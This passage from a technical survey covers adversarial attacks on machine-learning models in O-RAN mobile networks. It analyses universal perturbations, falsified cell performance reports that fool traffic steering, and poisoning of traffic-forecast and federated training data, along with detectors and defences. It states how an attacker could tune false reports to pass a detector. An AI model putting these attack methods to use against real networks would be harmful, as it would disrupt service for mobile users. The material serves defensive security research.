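$$\lVert u \rVert_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \Pr_x\big(C(x+u) \neq C(x)\big) \ge 1-\zeta$$

The first limits the size of the change. The second requires the change to alter the label of at least a share $1-\zeta$ of inputs, or 80% if $\zeta = 0.2$.

The search starts with $u = 0$ and goes through the recorded inputs one by one. If an input keeps its label after the attacker adds $u$, the algorithm finds a further change that flips the label, adds it to $u$, and brings $u$ back within the limit. It repeats this until $u$ flips the labels of enough inputs. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, an ordinary attack such as FGSM can supply the change at each step.

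The linear detector from the first section shows why one change can work on many inputs. The change that lowered one signal's score by 0.5 lowers every other signal's score by the same amount, so it hides all interference that scored less than 0.5 above the threshold. In a neural network, the best direction for the change varies from input to input, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the boundaries between labels are regular enough that a change in a single direction can push most inputs across them.

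In the linear case, the change that hides interference can't also make a clean signal look jammed, because it lowers the interference score of both. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that universal perturbations with no chosen target generally push most inputs towards a single label. An attack that makes the interference classifier label everything "no interference" hides the jammer, while one that makes it label everything "interference" causes only false alarms, which do little harm on this testbed. If half the signals were jammed, accuracy would be 50% in both cases, which is the reference line Gajjar and colleagues use for a successful attack. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether the attack would harm the network.

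### Why FGSM missed the deadline

FGSM took 1.4 seconds per spectrogram with MobileNetV2 as the surrogate model and 4 seconds with DenseNet121, both over the one-second limit for near-real-time control. New spectrograms kept arriving while the malicious xApp was computing, so it failed to alter 64.5% of them with MobileNetV2 and 87.5% with DenseNet121. These shares are consistent with a new spectrogram arriving about every half second. With a universal perturbation, the xApp only has to read the spectrogram, add the stored change and write the result back.

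The delay came largely from the choice of surrogates, which are both much larger than the target. The target took only 44 milliseconds to classify a spectrogram in the earlier study by Chiejina and colleagues. A smaller surrogate or a faster processor might bring FGSM within the limit. The universal perturbation lets the attacker use a large surrogate without slowing the attack.

### The interference classifier

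The testbed was similar to the one in the white-box study, but the spectrograms were in colour, so each had 49,152 values.

A fair comparison of FGSM and the universal perturbation needs a different limit $\epsilon$ for each, because FGSM changes nearly every value by the full $\epsilon$, while the universal perturbation changed values by only about 30% of $\epsilon$ on average. The table compares FGSM at $\epsilon$ = 0.2 with the universal perturbation at $\epsilon$ = 0.5. At these limits, the average change per value was about 0.19 for FGSM and 0.12 to 0.17 for the universal perturbation.

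| Surrogate | Agreement with target | Target's accuracy under FGSM | Target's accuracy under universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as target | 98.9% | 5.8% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 66.2% | 37.3% |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 76.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 81.0% | 72.0% |

The first row is a best case for the attacker, since a black-box attacker would match the target's design only by luck. The universal perturbation did more damage than FGSM with all of the other four surrogates except ResNet50, although Gajjar and colleagues describe it as better for all of them.

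A surrogate that agrees with the target on ordinary inputs does not always produce perturbations that transfer. ResNet50 agreed with the target 98.8% of the time, yet its universal perturbation was the least effective in the table, behind even the single-layer network's, which agreed only 62.3% of the time. The surrogate with the highest agreement, DenseNet121, was also the best one here, but an attacker who cannot test perturbations on the target cannot confirm that in advance.

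Gajjar and colleagues consider the black-box attack comparable to the white-box one, with a difference of only 0.09 in $\epsilon$. That difference is nearly as large as the $\epsilon$ of 0.1 that Chiejina and colleagues used to reduce accuracy to 0%. At $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the universal perturbation from DenseNet121 had almost no effect, leaving the target's accuracy at 98.8%. Not knowing the model therefore weakened the attack substantially when perturbations were small.

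They also compared four ways of computing the changes, using 350 observed decisions. DeepFool, which treats the boundary between labels as locally flat and steps towards its nearest point, worked best for individual inputs. FGSM worked best for universal perturbations. On the KPI classifier, where the surrogate matched the classifier's output 97.7% of the time, the universal perturbation also succeeded with a much smaller average change than perturbations computed separately for each input.

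In the network test, the phone sent data while the jammer was on. The universal perturbation hid the interference, so throughput fell and more data blocks failed. FGSM had a less consistent effect because some spectrograms reached the classifier unaltered. Gajjar and colleagues plot these results but do not give average losses. They used MobileNetV2 for both attacks because DenseNet121 was too slow for FGSM. The test therefore did not include their strongest universal attack, even though speed does not matter for a perturbation computed in advance.

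### Switching off cells at busy times

The power-saving rApp manages sites where a coverage cell serves a wide area and two smaller capacity cells add spectrum. It reads the PRB use of these cells and their neighbours over the last 12 time steps. A neural network then chooses one of six actions: turn the first capacity cell, the second, or both on or off.

When the model has six possible outputs, an attacker can do more damage by causing a particular wrong answer than by causing just any error. Gajjar and colleagues therefore used a targeted universal perturbation. The algorithm is the same, except that each step computes a change that produces the chosen label. They tested it on 40 days of PRB records, taken at 15-minute intervals from a real city network.

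| Surrogate | Agreement with target | Chosen action, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | Chosen action, $\epsilon$ = 0.5 | Any wrong action, $\epsilon$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as target | 99.8% | 18.7% | 78.6% | 95.3% |
| MobileNet | 99.6% | 14.6% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet | 99.8% | 1.4% | 59.1% | 89.6% |
| DenseNet | 99.4% | 1.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |
| Single layer | 84.5% | 14.5% | 32.7% | 68.5% |

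The last three columns are ASRs. The attack needed very large changes to control the rApp reliably. If PRB use runs from 0 to 1, $\epsilon$ = 0.5 allows the attacker to report a load of 80% as 30%. A larger limit did not always raise the ASR. With DenseNet, the ASR for the chosen action fell from 1.7% to zero when $\epsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.2. Gajjar and colleagues attribute this to values reaching the ends of their permitted range.

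An attacker has more time against rApps, but attacking a whole network involves many cells. PGD achieved a higher ASR for the chosen action, with a larger perturbation, but took 29.75 minutes for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each. At that rate, one machine could process about 250 inputs in a 15-minute interval, a limit that does not apply to the universal perturbation because it is the same for every input.

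They measured the effect on users with Keysight's RICtest emulator, in a network of three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells during a busy period. Users of those cells moved to the overlapping coverage cell, which became overloaded, and download throughput dropped sharply. This drop is again shown only in a plot, with no stated percentage. The phones still had a cell to use in this layout, but *KPI Poisoning* (2025) rates the potential harm to energy saving as high because switching off a group of cells could disconnect many phones.

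An rApp's design can limit the damage. *ONDT* (2026), which describes a virtual O-RAN test network, includes an energy-saving rApp that uses a model of PRB use to decide when to switch a cell off, but monitors users' actual throughput to decide when to switch it back on. An attacker who falsified only PRB use could still cause a wrong switch-off, but the fall in throughput should prompt the rApp to switch the cell back on. In tests without an attacker, this rApp cut energy use by about 35% and increased throughput outages by 3 to 4 percentage points.

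### When the attacker cannot rewrite past readings

Altering all 12 readings in the rApp's input requires access to stored history. In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil tested an attacker who can change only the current reading. The targeted model uses a cell's last six traffic readings to predict how much capacity the cell will need. The attacker estimates the cell's traffic by listening to unencrypted control messages, and changes it by making the attacker's own phones send more data or disconnect.

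At each step, the attacker predicts the next traffic value and uses the target or a surrogate to get the forecast for extra traffic, less traffic and no change. The attacker then picks the option with the highest expected cost to the operator, which includes both unused capacity and shortages. In tests on recorded traffic, changes equal to 10% of peak traffic raised the average cost from 0.13 to 0.31 when the attacker predicted future traffic accurately.

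Producing 10% of a cell's peak traffic requires many active phones or very heavy use of a few, whereas a malicious rApp can just write a false number. But tighter write permissions and checks for false entries would not stop the attack with phones, because the traffic is real and the readings are accurate.

### Distillation and adversarial training

Gajjar and colleagues tested both defensive distillation, which had seemed effective in the white-box study, and adversarial training. For the latter, they made seven altered versions of each of 1,500 spectrograms, with $\epsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.5, and trained on these together with the originals.

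Neither stopped the attack on the interference classifier. Distillation raised the average change needed by 0.05 and adversarial training raised it by 0.16, to 0.35. These figures imply the following sizes:

| Defence | Average change needed per value | Equivalent on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 48 |
| Distillation | 0.24 | 61 |
| Adversarial training | 0.35 | 89 |

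The starting point of 0.19 is higher than the 0.16 at which DenseNet121's universal perturbation had already reduced accuracy to 37.3%, so the two tests probably used different settings. The increases are therefore more informative than the absolute sizes.

Gajjar and colleagues define the average change as a Euclidean length, but their spectrogram figures can't be lengths. An FGSM change of 0.05 in each of the 49,152 values would have a length of about 11, and they report 0.05. Their rApp figures probably are lengths, because they exceed 1 even though no single value could change by more than 0.5. The two sets of figures are therefore not comparable.

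According to the researchers, distillation is weak against this attack because the surrogate copies the target's decisions. The attack uses only the surrogate's gradient, so its success supports the suspicion that the near-complete recovery in the white-box study came partly from hiding the target's gradient.

The test of adversarial training favoured the defender because the altered training examples came from DenseNet121, the same surrogate the attacker used. An operator would not know which surrogate an attacker would use. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026), a survey, warns that adversarial training can fit known attacks too closely and become less effective against new ones. On the rApp, adversarial training again did better than distillation overall, although distillation was more effective against small perturbations.

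### Whether anyone would notice

Chiejina and colleagues could see the alteration in a spectrogram at $\epsilon$ = 0.03. A change of 0.35 is more than ten times as large, so an automatic comparison with recent spectrograms should detect it. Even the 0.19 needed without a defence is large. Gajjar and colleagues show an image altered at $\epsilon$ = 0.05 that fooled the classifier, but universal perturbations of that size from the same surrogate left accuracy at 99.3%, so the image is not typical of a successful attack.

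Neither defence checks for unusual inputs, and Gajjar and colleagues leave anomaly detection on the shared database to future work. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025) explores using large language models to detect manipulated data in that database.

A universal perturbation is easier to detect by averaging, because it adds the same pattern to every spectrogram. Suppose each pixel normally varies by about 0.2 between spectrograms. The average of 100 independent spectrograms would vary by only 0.02, so a constant shift of 0.16 would stand out against a clean average recorded under similar traffic. Collecting 100 spectrograms would take less than a minute. An attacker could evade this check by switching between several universal perturbations.

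A plausibility check for the rApp could compare several KPIs. If the reported PRB use falls from 80% to 30% while the number of connected users and their throughput stay the same, the PRB reading is probably false. The emulator recorded all three KPIs, but the rApp's model used only the PRB readings.

An attacker who can overwrite data may not need a perturbation. The attacker could save a spectrogram from a period without interference and write it over a jammed one, or replace the rApp's daytime load with readings from a quiet night. These records are genuine, so they would look normal on their own, and replaying them requires neither a surrogate nor a gradient. Gajjar and colleagues did not compare their attack with replay, so it is unclear how much an attacker with write access gains from training a surrogate.

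## False performance reports that distort traffic steering

A base station can mislead a model through its own KPI reports, which go into the RIC's database, without overwriting anything there. If the company running the station is dishonest, the false figures arrive over a protected link with valid credentials. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes APATE, an attack in which a cell falsifies its KPIs so that the network sends it more phones. The attack targets the traffic-steering system in the O-RAN Software Community's reference software.

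### How a report becomes a handover

According to the O-RAN Software Community's *Traffic Steering Use Case*, the system should improve service for the worst-served priority users, with service measured by a user's average throughput. The O-RAN Software Community's *User’s Guide* for the steering xApp explains how several xApps share the work:

1. A monitoring xApp collects KPIs from the base stations and stores them in the shared database.
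2. An anomaly-detection xApp regularly checks the phones' measurements and reports any phone whose connection has deteriorated.
3. The steering xApp asks a prediction xApp about that phone.
4. The prediction xApp reads the KPIs of the phone and the cells, and forecasts the phone's throughput in its current cell and in each neighbouring cell.
5. The steering xApp orders a handover if the download forecast for the current cell is too far below a neighbour's. The operator sets the margin, which is 5% in the guide's example.

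In a sample message from the guide, a train passenger's forecast is 2 Mbit/s in the current cell and 1 and 5 Mbit/s in two neighbouring cells. The steering xApp moves the passenger to the 5 Mbit/s cell. Suppose the 1 Mbit/s cell falsely reports that it is almost idle, which raises its forecast to 6 Mbit/s. If the xApp picks the highest forecast, it moves the passenger to that cell, where they get 1 Mbit/s, half of what the old cell provided and a fifth of what the best cell offered.

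In this example, the forecast was reasonable for the KPIs in the database, and the steering xApp followed its policy. Adversarial training would therefore not help, as with the phones that reported false locations. An attacker can also look for KPI values that the model handles badly, and may then not need to falsify the reports as much.

A false report may not have to differ much from the true values when several cells offer similar service. The O-RAN Software Community's *QoE Predictor Overview* shows a sample output with download forecasts between 12,576 and 12,663 for five cells, a spread of only 0.7%. If the current cell's forecast is 12,650, the lowest-ranked cell's forecast would have to rise by about 6%, to about 13,316, to trigger a handover under the 5% rule.

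A false report can't pull in a phone with a good connection, because the steering xApp only considers phones whose connection is deteriorating. Once a phone has moved, however, the same false KPIs also raise the forecast for its new cell. The anomaly-detection xApp may report the phone again, but the steering xApp will leave it there because no neighbour appears better.

### How APATE chooses its false values

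The attack assumes that different companies run cells in the same area and share users. *Rogue Cell* cites specifications for such sharing from 3GPP and from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. A user pays the home operator, which pays whichever company's cell provides the service. A company could therefore earn more by attracting users whom its neighbours would serve better.

The attacker controls the reports from its own cell and knows how the network's steering system works. It trains a surrogate of the prediction model and uses the surrogate to find a small change to the cell's KPIs that raises the forecast. It then sends the altered KPIs to the RIC as ordinary reports, and the monitoring xApp stores them in the database.

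*Rogue Cell* writes the search for the change $\delta^*$ as

$$R_{\text{adv}} = R + \delta^*, \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; L\big(Q(R+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $R$ is the cell's true report, $Q$ is the prediction model, $y$ is the correct forecast and $L$ is the loss. The formula describes the attack only loosely, because a loss of this kind usually grows whether the forecast is too high or too low, while the attacker wants only forecasts that are too high. The formula also sets no limit on $\delta$, although the attacker looks for the smallest change that works.

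The search uses HopSkipJump, which Habler and colleagues used for a malicious phone. HopSkipJump works on class labels, so an attacker has to divide the throughput forecasts into classes such as "low" and "high". The attacker sends all the queries to the surrogate and so avoids the long wait that an attack from a phone would involve.

The attacker alters KPIs about its own cell. The cell-level KPIs in the steering loop include throughput, PRB use and the number of connected phones. The attacker does not need to change other cells' reports, and a dishonest cell could not do so.

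A surrogate is easy to train if the network uses the public reference model, but harder if the model is private. A cell's operator knows its own reports and can see which phones arrive, but it does not receive the forecasts or its competitors' KPIs.

### The testbed

The testbed combined real RIC software with a simulated radio network of 6 cells and 50 phones. The RIC ran the anomaly-detection, prediction and steering xApps in a Kubernetes cluster, and the simulator ran separately on a cloud server.

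At the end of each step, the simulator sent the KPIs of all phones and cells to the RIC. The steering xApp sent back handover requests, which the simulator carried out. The false reports therefore passed through the whole decision loop, which makes this a stronger test than altering stored records offline.

The two parts communicated through a web interface, so the test did not include the E2 link. That matters little for APATE, which does not tamper with the link. The simulated radio conditions matter more, because the gain depends on how many phones are near the edge of the attacker's cell and how similar the neighbouring cells are, and six simulated cells cover only a few such arrangements.

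### How many users the cell gained

*Rogue Cell* reports that the attacker's cell received an allocation 248.5% greater than in the benign case. The baseline is the same cell when it reports honestly. It then served 4.27 phones on average, compared with 10.61 during the attack:

$$\frac{10.61}{4.27} \approx 2.485, \qquad \frac{10.61-4.27}{4.27} \approx 1.485$$

The cell therefore had 248.5% of its normal number of phones, an increase of 148.5%. An increase of 248.5% would have brought it to 14.88 phones.

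The percentage is also large because the cell started with few phones, about half the 8.33 it would have had if the 50 phones were divided equally among the 6 cells. For a cell that started with 8.33 phones, gaining the same 6.34 would be a 76% increase. If all 50 phones stayed connected, the attacker's share of them rose from 8.5% to 21.2%, and the average number of phones per cell in the other five fell from 9.1 to 7.9.

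These figures measure the attacker's gain and do not show how much throughput the phones lost. A phone that moved from a crowded cell to the attacker's quiet one could have benefited. The first few phones to arrive would probably lose the least, and the loss would grow as the cell filled up.

### How MARRS checks the reports

The same paper proposes a detector called MARRS (monitoring adversarial RAN reports), which can run as an xApp. It is built from autoencoders, which compress their input into a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from that list. An autoencoder trained only on honest reports should rebuild honest reports accurately and false ones badly. MARRS only labels reports as trusted or untrusted, but autoencoders can also remove backdoor triggers from data, as a later section explains.

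These autoencoders use long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that processes sequences by carrying information from one time step to the next. Each autoencoder processes a window of consecutive reports, and each report contains 11 measurements. Five are the cell's throughput, PRBs, number of phones, arrivals and departures. The other six are the mean and standard deviation of the phones' download throughput, signal strength, and ratio of signal to interference and noise.

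MARRS works in two stages. It first trains an autoencoder for each cell, which compresses the cell's measurements into a list $e_i$. It then joins that list to the average of the other cells' lists:

$$x_i^{(2)} = \left(e_i,\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of cells. A second autoencoder learns to rebuild the cell's original measurements from this combination. If its error reaches a threshold, MARRS labels the report untrusted. The operator chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more false reports but raises more false alarms.

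The second stage lets MARRS account for conditions in other cells. A sudden rise in one cell's throughput may be normal when the whole network is busy but suspicious when the other cells are quiet. Each neighbour makes up a fifth of the average in a network of six cells but would make up only about a thousandth in a network of 1,000, so an operator of a network that large would probably have to average only nearby cells.

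### What 99.2% accuracy means

MARRS reached an accuracy of 99.2% and an F1 score of 0.978. F1 balances missed attacks against false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of malicious reports that the detector catches, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $FN$ is the number of malicious reports it misses. Unlike accuracy, F1 does not count honest reports that the detector correctly accepts.

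*Rogue Cell* does not state what share of the test samples was malicious, but these two results imply that it was roughly 18%. An accuracy of 99.2% means 8 errors per 1,000 samples, so $FP + FN = 8$, and an F1 of 0.978 then requires a $TP$ of about 178. Some of the paper's other results do not fit that share. If 18% of the samples were malicious, a detector that labelled every report benign would have had an accuracy of about 82% and an F1 of zero.

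Attacks should be much rarer than that in a real network, so false alarms would be a bigger problem. Suppose the 8 errors were 4 missed attacks and 4 false alarms. MARRS would then catch 98% of malicious samples and wrongly flag 0.5% of honest ones. If only 1 in 1,000 samples were malicious, 100,000 samples would produce about 98 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so five out of six alarms would be false.

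An extended version, S-MARRS, reduces false alarms by taking a majority vote over several consecutive windows. With five windows, at least three would have to look suspicious to raise an alarm. This would almost eliminate false alarms if they occurred independently in 0.5% of windows. But real disturbances often last longer than one window, so the improvement would be smaller. A crowd leaving a stadium, for example, could produce unusual reports for many minutes. An attacker could also avoid detection by keeping its false reports too brief to make most of the windows suspicious, but it would then influence fewer handovers.

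### An attacker who expects the detector

*Rogue Cell* did not test MARRS against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would look for a report that raises the forecast and also passes the check:

$$\max_{\delta}\; Q(R+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell\big(F(R+\delta),\, R+\delta\big) < T$$

Here $F$ is the attacker's copy of the detector, $\ell$ is the error in rebuilding the report, and $T$ is the threshold. The attacker can train this copy on years of its own cell's reports. Its phones' readings reach the RIC through its base station, so it can change all 11 measurements together consistently. It does not have the other cells' data, but it could estimate their average from the time of day and its own traffic.

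This stricter condition would probably reduce the number of phones the attacker gains, but the published test does not show by how much.

A cell that sends exaggerated reports from its first day in the network might escape detection. MARRS trains a separate model for each cell, so that cell's model would learn the exaggerated reports as normal. To prevent this, the operator would need training data that the cell's owner did not supply.

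Independent measurements would also help after training. In many sharing arrangements, a user's traffic passes through the home operator's core network, so that operator could compare the throughput it observes with the throughput the cell reports. The RIC also has a record of how many phones it has sent to each cell, so it could flag a cell that reports being empty after receiving several.

### A malicious xApp in the same loop

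The malicious xApp in the 2024 study by Dayaratne and colleagues can write to the shared database, so it could lower the KPIs of competing cells as well as raise those of a favoured one. Each change could then be smaller. In the sample forecasts above, a 3% increase for one cell and a 3% decrease for the current cell would be enough to cause a handover.

They also describe attacks on the steering system that do not alter the KPIs. A malicious xApp could send false routing tables, which tell the platform where to deliver messages between xApps. Receivers do not check who sent the tables, so requests for a forecast would then go to a fake prediction xApp whose answers the attacker chooses. An attacker could also flood the RIC with handover requests that contradict the genuine ones, overloading the component that resolves conflicts.

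Dayaratne and colleagues expect effects ranging from poor steering for one user to a large outage. They did not run an experiment, so they have no figure to compare with APATE's 6.34 extra phones.

The proposed defences are also untested. One model would learn how each xApp normally uses the database and raise an alarm when that changes, and another would look for suspicious patterns in an xApp's source code. Other defences are narrow permissions and isolated zones that stop xApps from communicating unless their work requires it.

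These defences monitor xApps, so they would miss APATE, in which no xApp does anything unusual. MARRS monitors the values in reports, so it might detect this attack. However, if a malicious xApp overwrote an honest cell's KPIs, MARRS might detect the false values but attribute them to the cell. The operator could find the real source by comparing the database entry with the original E2 message.

Numerical checks can also miss changes to text. Dayaratne and colleagues (2025) describe a malicious xApp that replaces Latin letters in the names of signalling messages with nearly identical Cyrillic or Armenian ones, so that a program would treat a name that looks unchanged to a person as a different message. The attack targets an anomaly detector. The steering loop also depends on an anomaly detector, although the reference version checks radio measurements.

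### Random changes to the reports

A University of Surrey team presented the third study, *KPI Poisoning*, at an IEEE conference in October 2024. Despite the title, its experiment tests evasion, because the false KPIs reach models that are already trained. The attacker either tampers with the E2 link or controls a base station. *Rogue Cell* claims to be the first to treat cells as possible attackers, but the Surrey team had already included compromised base stations. APATE adds a financial motive and values chosen to fool a particular model.

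The Surrey team recorded three hours of data from a commercial emulator with 50 phones and three base stations. Every second, the team collected six KPIs for each phone: throughput, PRBs used and packets per second, each for uploads and downloads. It then replaced the KPIs of randomly chosen phones with synthetic values for randomly chosen periods.

To create these values, the team fitted a multivariate normal distribution to each phone's KPIs, capturing the average of each KPI and how the KPIs vary together. They then multiplied the averages and covariances by a factor between 1.2 and 1.5. Throughput and PRB use therefore rise in proportion, so a check on throughput per PRB would probably not detect the change.

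The detector was an LSTM trained on labelled genuine and synthetic data. It caught between 62% and 99% of the false data, and did better with larger factors and longer sequences of records. Suppose, for example, that a phone's throughput averages 10 Mbit/s with a standard deviation of 2 Mbit/s. A factor of 1.2 raises the average to 12 Mbit/s, only one standard deviation higher, so many false readings look normal. The average of nine independent readings has a standard deviation of about 0.67 Mbit/s, so the same shift is three standard deviations and easier to detect.

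Longer sequences also take longer to collect. The detector processed its input in 40 to 50 milliseconds, but collecting nine records at one per second takes nine seconds. Until false records fill the sequence, its input mixes true and false data, and the steering xApp may move the phone before then.

The results may also be optimistic. The detector was trained and tested on the same kind of synthetic data, whereas MARRS did not need examples of attacks to train its autoencoders. Unlike values drawn from a normal distribution, real traffic comes in bursts, so the LSTM may have learned to recognise artificial data instead of inflated KPIs. The smallest factor tested was 1.2, but an attacker who needs to raise a forecast by only 6% might manage with a smaller change, and the smaller changes tested were already the hardest to detect.

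*KPI Poisoning* rates the potential harm to traffic steering as high because false throughput reports could cause many wrong handovers. This rating is a judgement, since no steering xApp acted on the altered data.

| Study | Who alters the KPIs | How the values are chosen | Effect on steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rogue Cell* | Operator of a cell | Search on a surrogate | 4.27 phones become 10.61 | 99.2% accuracy, F1 of 0.978 |
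| Dayaratne and colleagues (2024) | Malicious xApp | Not specified | Argued, not measured | Proposed, not tested |
| *KPI Poisoning* | Attacker on E2, or a compromised base station | Random values, scaled by 1.2 to 1.5 | Argued, not measured | 62% to 99% of false data caught |

### Acting on an alarm

The detector in *KPI Poisoning* checks each report before the xApps receive it and tags it as genuine or false. Each xApp then decides what to do. In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, members of the same team turned the detector into a separate xApp with its own subscription to the KPIs. They combined it with checks on E2 messages and the xApps' code, and the whole system added less than 80 milliseconds of delay for a network of 500 phones.

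A separate xApp is easier to install, but it receives the reports at the same time as the other xApps, so the steering xApp could act on a false report before the alarm arrives unless the RIC holds the report back. Waiting 80 milliseconds should be acceptable for a handover decision that can take up to a second, but not for the fastest control loops, which have only 10 milliseconds.

The operator must also decide how to treat a cell after an alarm. One option in *KPI Poisoning* is to discard the suspicious reports and notify the management system. Without current KPIs, the prediction xApp may be unable to recommend that cell, so a false alarm would push users away from an honest operator. An attacker who could make a competitor's reports look false would then gain users without exaggerating its own performance. Falling back on the phones' signal measurements would be safer than excluding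 the cell, although the network would temporarily lose the benefit of load balancing.

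## Poisoned training data in traffic prediction and classification

If a network later trains a model on a false report, the report can do harm long after the handover it caused. Mayhoub and colleagues mention botnets of compromised phones as one source of false training data. A single dishonest base station could also supply false data through its own traffic records.

Operators forecast traffic so they can assign capacity before a cell fills up, switch off cells they don't need and plan new ones. A forecast that is too low leaves users short of capacity, and one that is too high wastes energy and spectrum.

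A forecasting model learns to predict a cell's traffic from its recent readings and from readings at the same time on earlier days. The correct answer in each training example is the next reading, so a base station that falsifies its traffic records controls both the inputs and the answers. An attacker on the traffic-steering system did not have this control, because expert rules assigned the labels.

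### How an attacker computes false records

*Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zheng and Li, 2022) tested this attack on Telecom Italia's records of text messages, calls and internet use in Milan and Trentino. Zheng and Li chose 100 cells in each area and treated each as a base station that uploads its records to a central server. Twenty of the 100 were malicious. Each malicious station had access only to its own data, did not cooperate with the others, and could change a value by at most 20% of the difference between its highest and lowest traffic. For example, if a cell's traffic ranged from 0 to 50 gigabytes per hour, the station could change each value by up to 10 gigabytes.

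Unlike in evasion, the attacker has to predict how training on the false records will change a model that does not exist yet, which leads to two nested problems:

$$\max_{\delta_x,\,\delta_y} \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \big(f_{\hat\theta}(x)-y\big)^2 \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \big(f_\theta(x+\delta_x)-(y+\delta_y)\big)^2$$

The second part is the server's training, which fits the model $f$ to the false records. The first part is the attacker's aim, which is for the resulting model to have a large error on the true records $D$. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every small change to the records, so the attack uses a shortcut:

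1. Train a surrogate model for one step on the false records.
2. Measure the surrogate's error on the true records.
3. Calculate how each false value contributed to that error.
4. Adjust the false values to increase the error, keep them within the limit, and repeat.

One station's records are a small part of the server's data, so changes that ruin a model trained only on those records may have little effect on the server's model. Zheng and Li therefore apply the changes to a random 20% of the station's examples at each step and leave the rest unchanged, which imitates a training set that is mostly clean.

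The attack also changes each training example separately. In a real series, the same hourly reading is the value to predict in one example and an input in several later ones. If the server collected the raw series and built the examples itself, the attacker would have to use the same false value in all of them, which would probably weaken the attack.

### How much the error grew, and whether filtering helped

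The table shows the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared forecasting errors, for an LSTM trained on the records of all 100 cells. The last column shows the result with the best of the three defences Zheng and Li tested.

| Data | No attack | Poisoned | Poisoned, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, texts | 0.317 | 0.580 | 0.339 |
| Milan, calls | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.090 |
| Milan, internet | 0.108 | 0.368 | 0.137 |
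| Trentino, texts | 2.008 | 3.596 | 2.432 |
| Trentino, calls | 0.672 | 1.140 | 1.537 |
| Trentino, internet | 3.845 | 6.402 | 3.107 |

Poisoning raised the MSE by 66% to 240%. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the typical forecast worsened by less than these percentages. For internet traffic in Milan, the MSE more than tripled but the average absolute error only doubled. The attack did more damage than random noise within the same limit, and it still worked when the attacker's surrogate model had a different design from the server's. The error rose steadily as Zheng and Li increased the number of malicious stations.

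Traffic rarely changes much from one reading to the next, so the filter adds up the differences between neighbouring readings in each training example and removes the examples with the largest totals. A more common filter, which removes the examples furthest from the average, often made matters worse because it discarded many genuine records. Adding random noise to the training data helped little.

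Calls in Trentino were an exception, since all three defences left a larger error than the poisoned data alone. The filter may have removed genuine surges in traffic, which an operator most needs to predict. It also removed 20% of the examples, exactly the share of malicious stations, and an operator would have to guess that share. Zheng and Li did not test an attacker who keeps the false series smooth to pass the filter.

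*Exploring Multiclass Data Poisoning within an Industrial 5G Private Network* (Paracha, Baiyekusi and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of model with 10%, 15% and 20% of the data poisoned. At 20%, performance fell by about 6–7% for a support vector machine, a decision tree and a random forest, but by only 2% for a neural network. All four models made the network less stable instead of improving it.

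This ranking may not hold for other attacks. Zheng and Li's forecasting models were also neural networks but deteriorated far more, probably because the attacker used a neural network's gradients to choose the false records.

Another defence limits how many models a false record can affect. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the training data into 15 parts, trained a separate model on each and let the models vote. The attack caused fewer than 1% of the targeted examples to be misclassified when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, and 28% when 40% was poisoned.

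Each false record can change at most one vote, but eight well-placed records could in principle change the majority among 15 votes. The smallest test used about 2,500 poisoned examples, far more than eight, so the method's success depended on the particular attack. Splitting the data into more parts would strengthen the guarantee, but with 500 parts each model had so little data that accuracy fell from about 80% to 50%. Energy use also rose by more than 200 watt-hours, or over 10%. Losada and colleagues propose the method for O-RAN but tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, so its effect on network data is unknown.

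### Federated learning gives each client direct influence

Traffic records can reveal users' habits, so an operator may prefer not to collect them centrally. In federated learning, the clients (here, base stations) keep their data and train the model themselves. In each round, the server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, which is the change in the model's parameters. The server then averages the updates:

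$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k$$

Here $\theta^t$ is the model in round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s update and $n$ is the number of clients in the round. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) describes an O-RAN version with an extra level, in which the near-real-time RIC combines the base stations' updates and the non-real-time RIC combines the results.

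The server never receives the training data, so it cannot filter out false records. A malicious client can train correctly on false data, which *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) calls data poisoning, or skip the training and send arbitrary numbers, which it calls model poisoning. Model poisoning is more powerful because averaging does not limit the size of any one client's update. If one of ten clients multiplies its update by 1,000, it moves the model by 100 times the original update.

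Each of Zheng and Li's malicious stations started from the reverse of the server's last update, adjusted the model to increase the error on its own data, and multiplied the result by 1,000 or more. For internet traffic in Milan, the mean squared error rose from 0.11 to 35 million. An operator would immediately notice such a useless model but would still have to find the stations responsible.

### Robust aggregation

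Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that reduces the influence of unusual updates. Zheng and Li tested three such rules. The median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Multi-Krum averages only the updates closest to their neighbours.

| Defence, internet traffic in Milan | MSE under attack |
|---|---|
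| None | 35 million |
| Median | 3.8 million |
| Trimmed mean | 800 million |
| Multi-Krum | 140 million |
| Size check | 0.156 |
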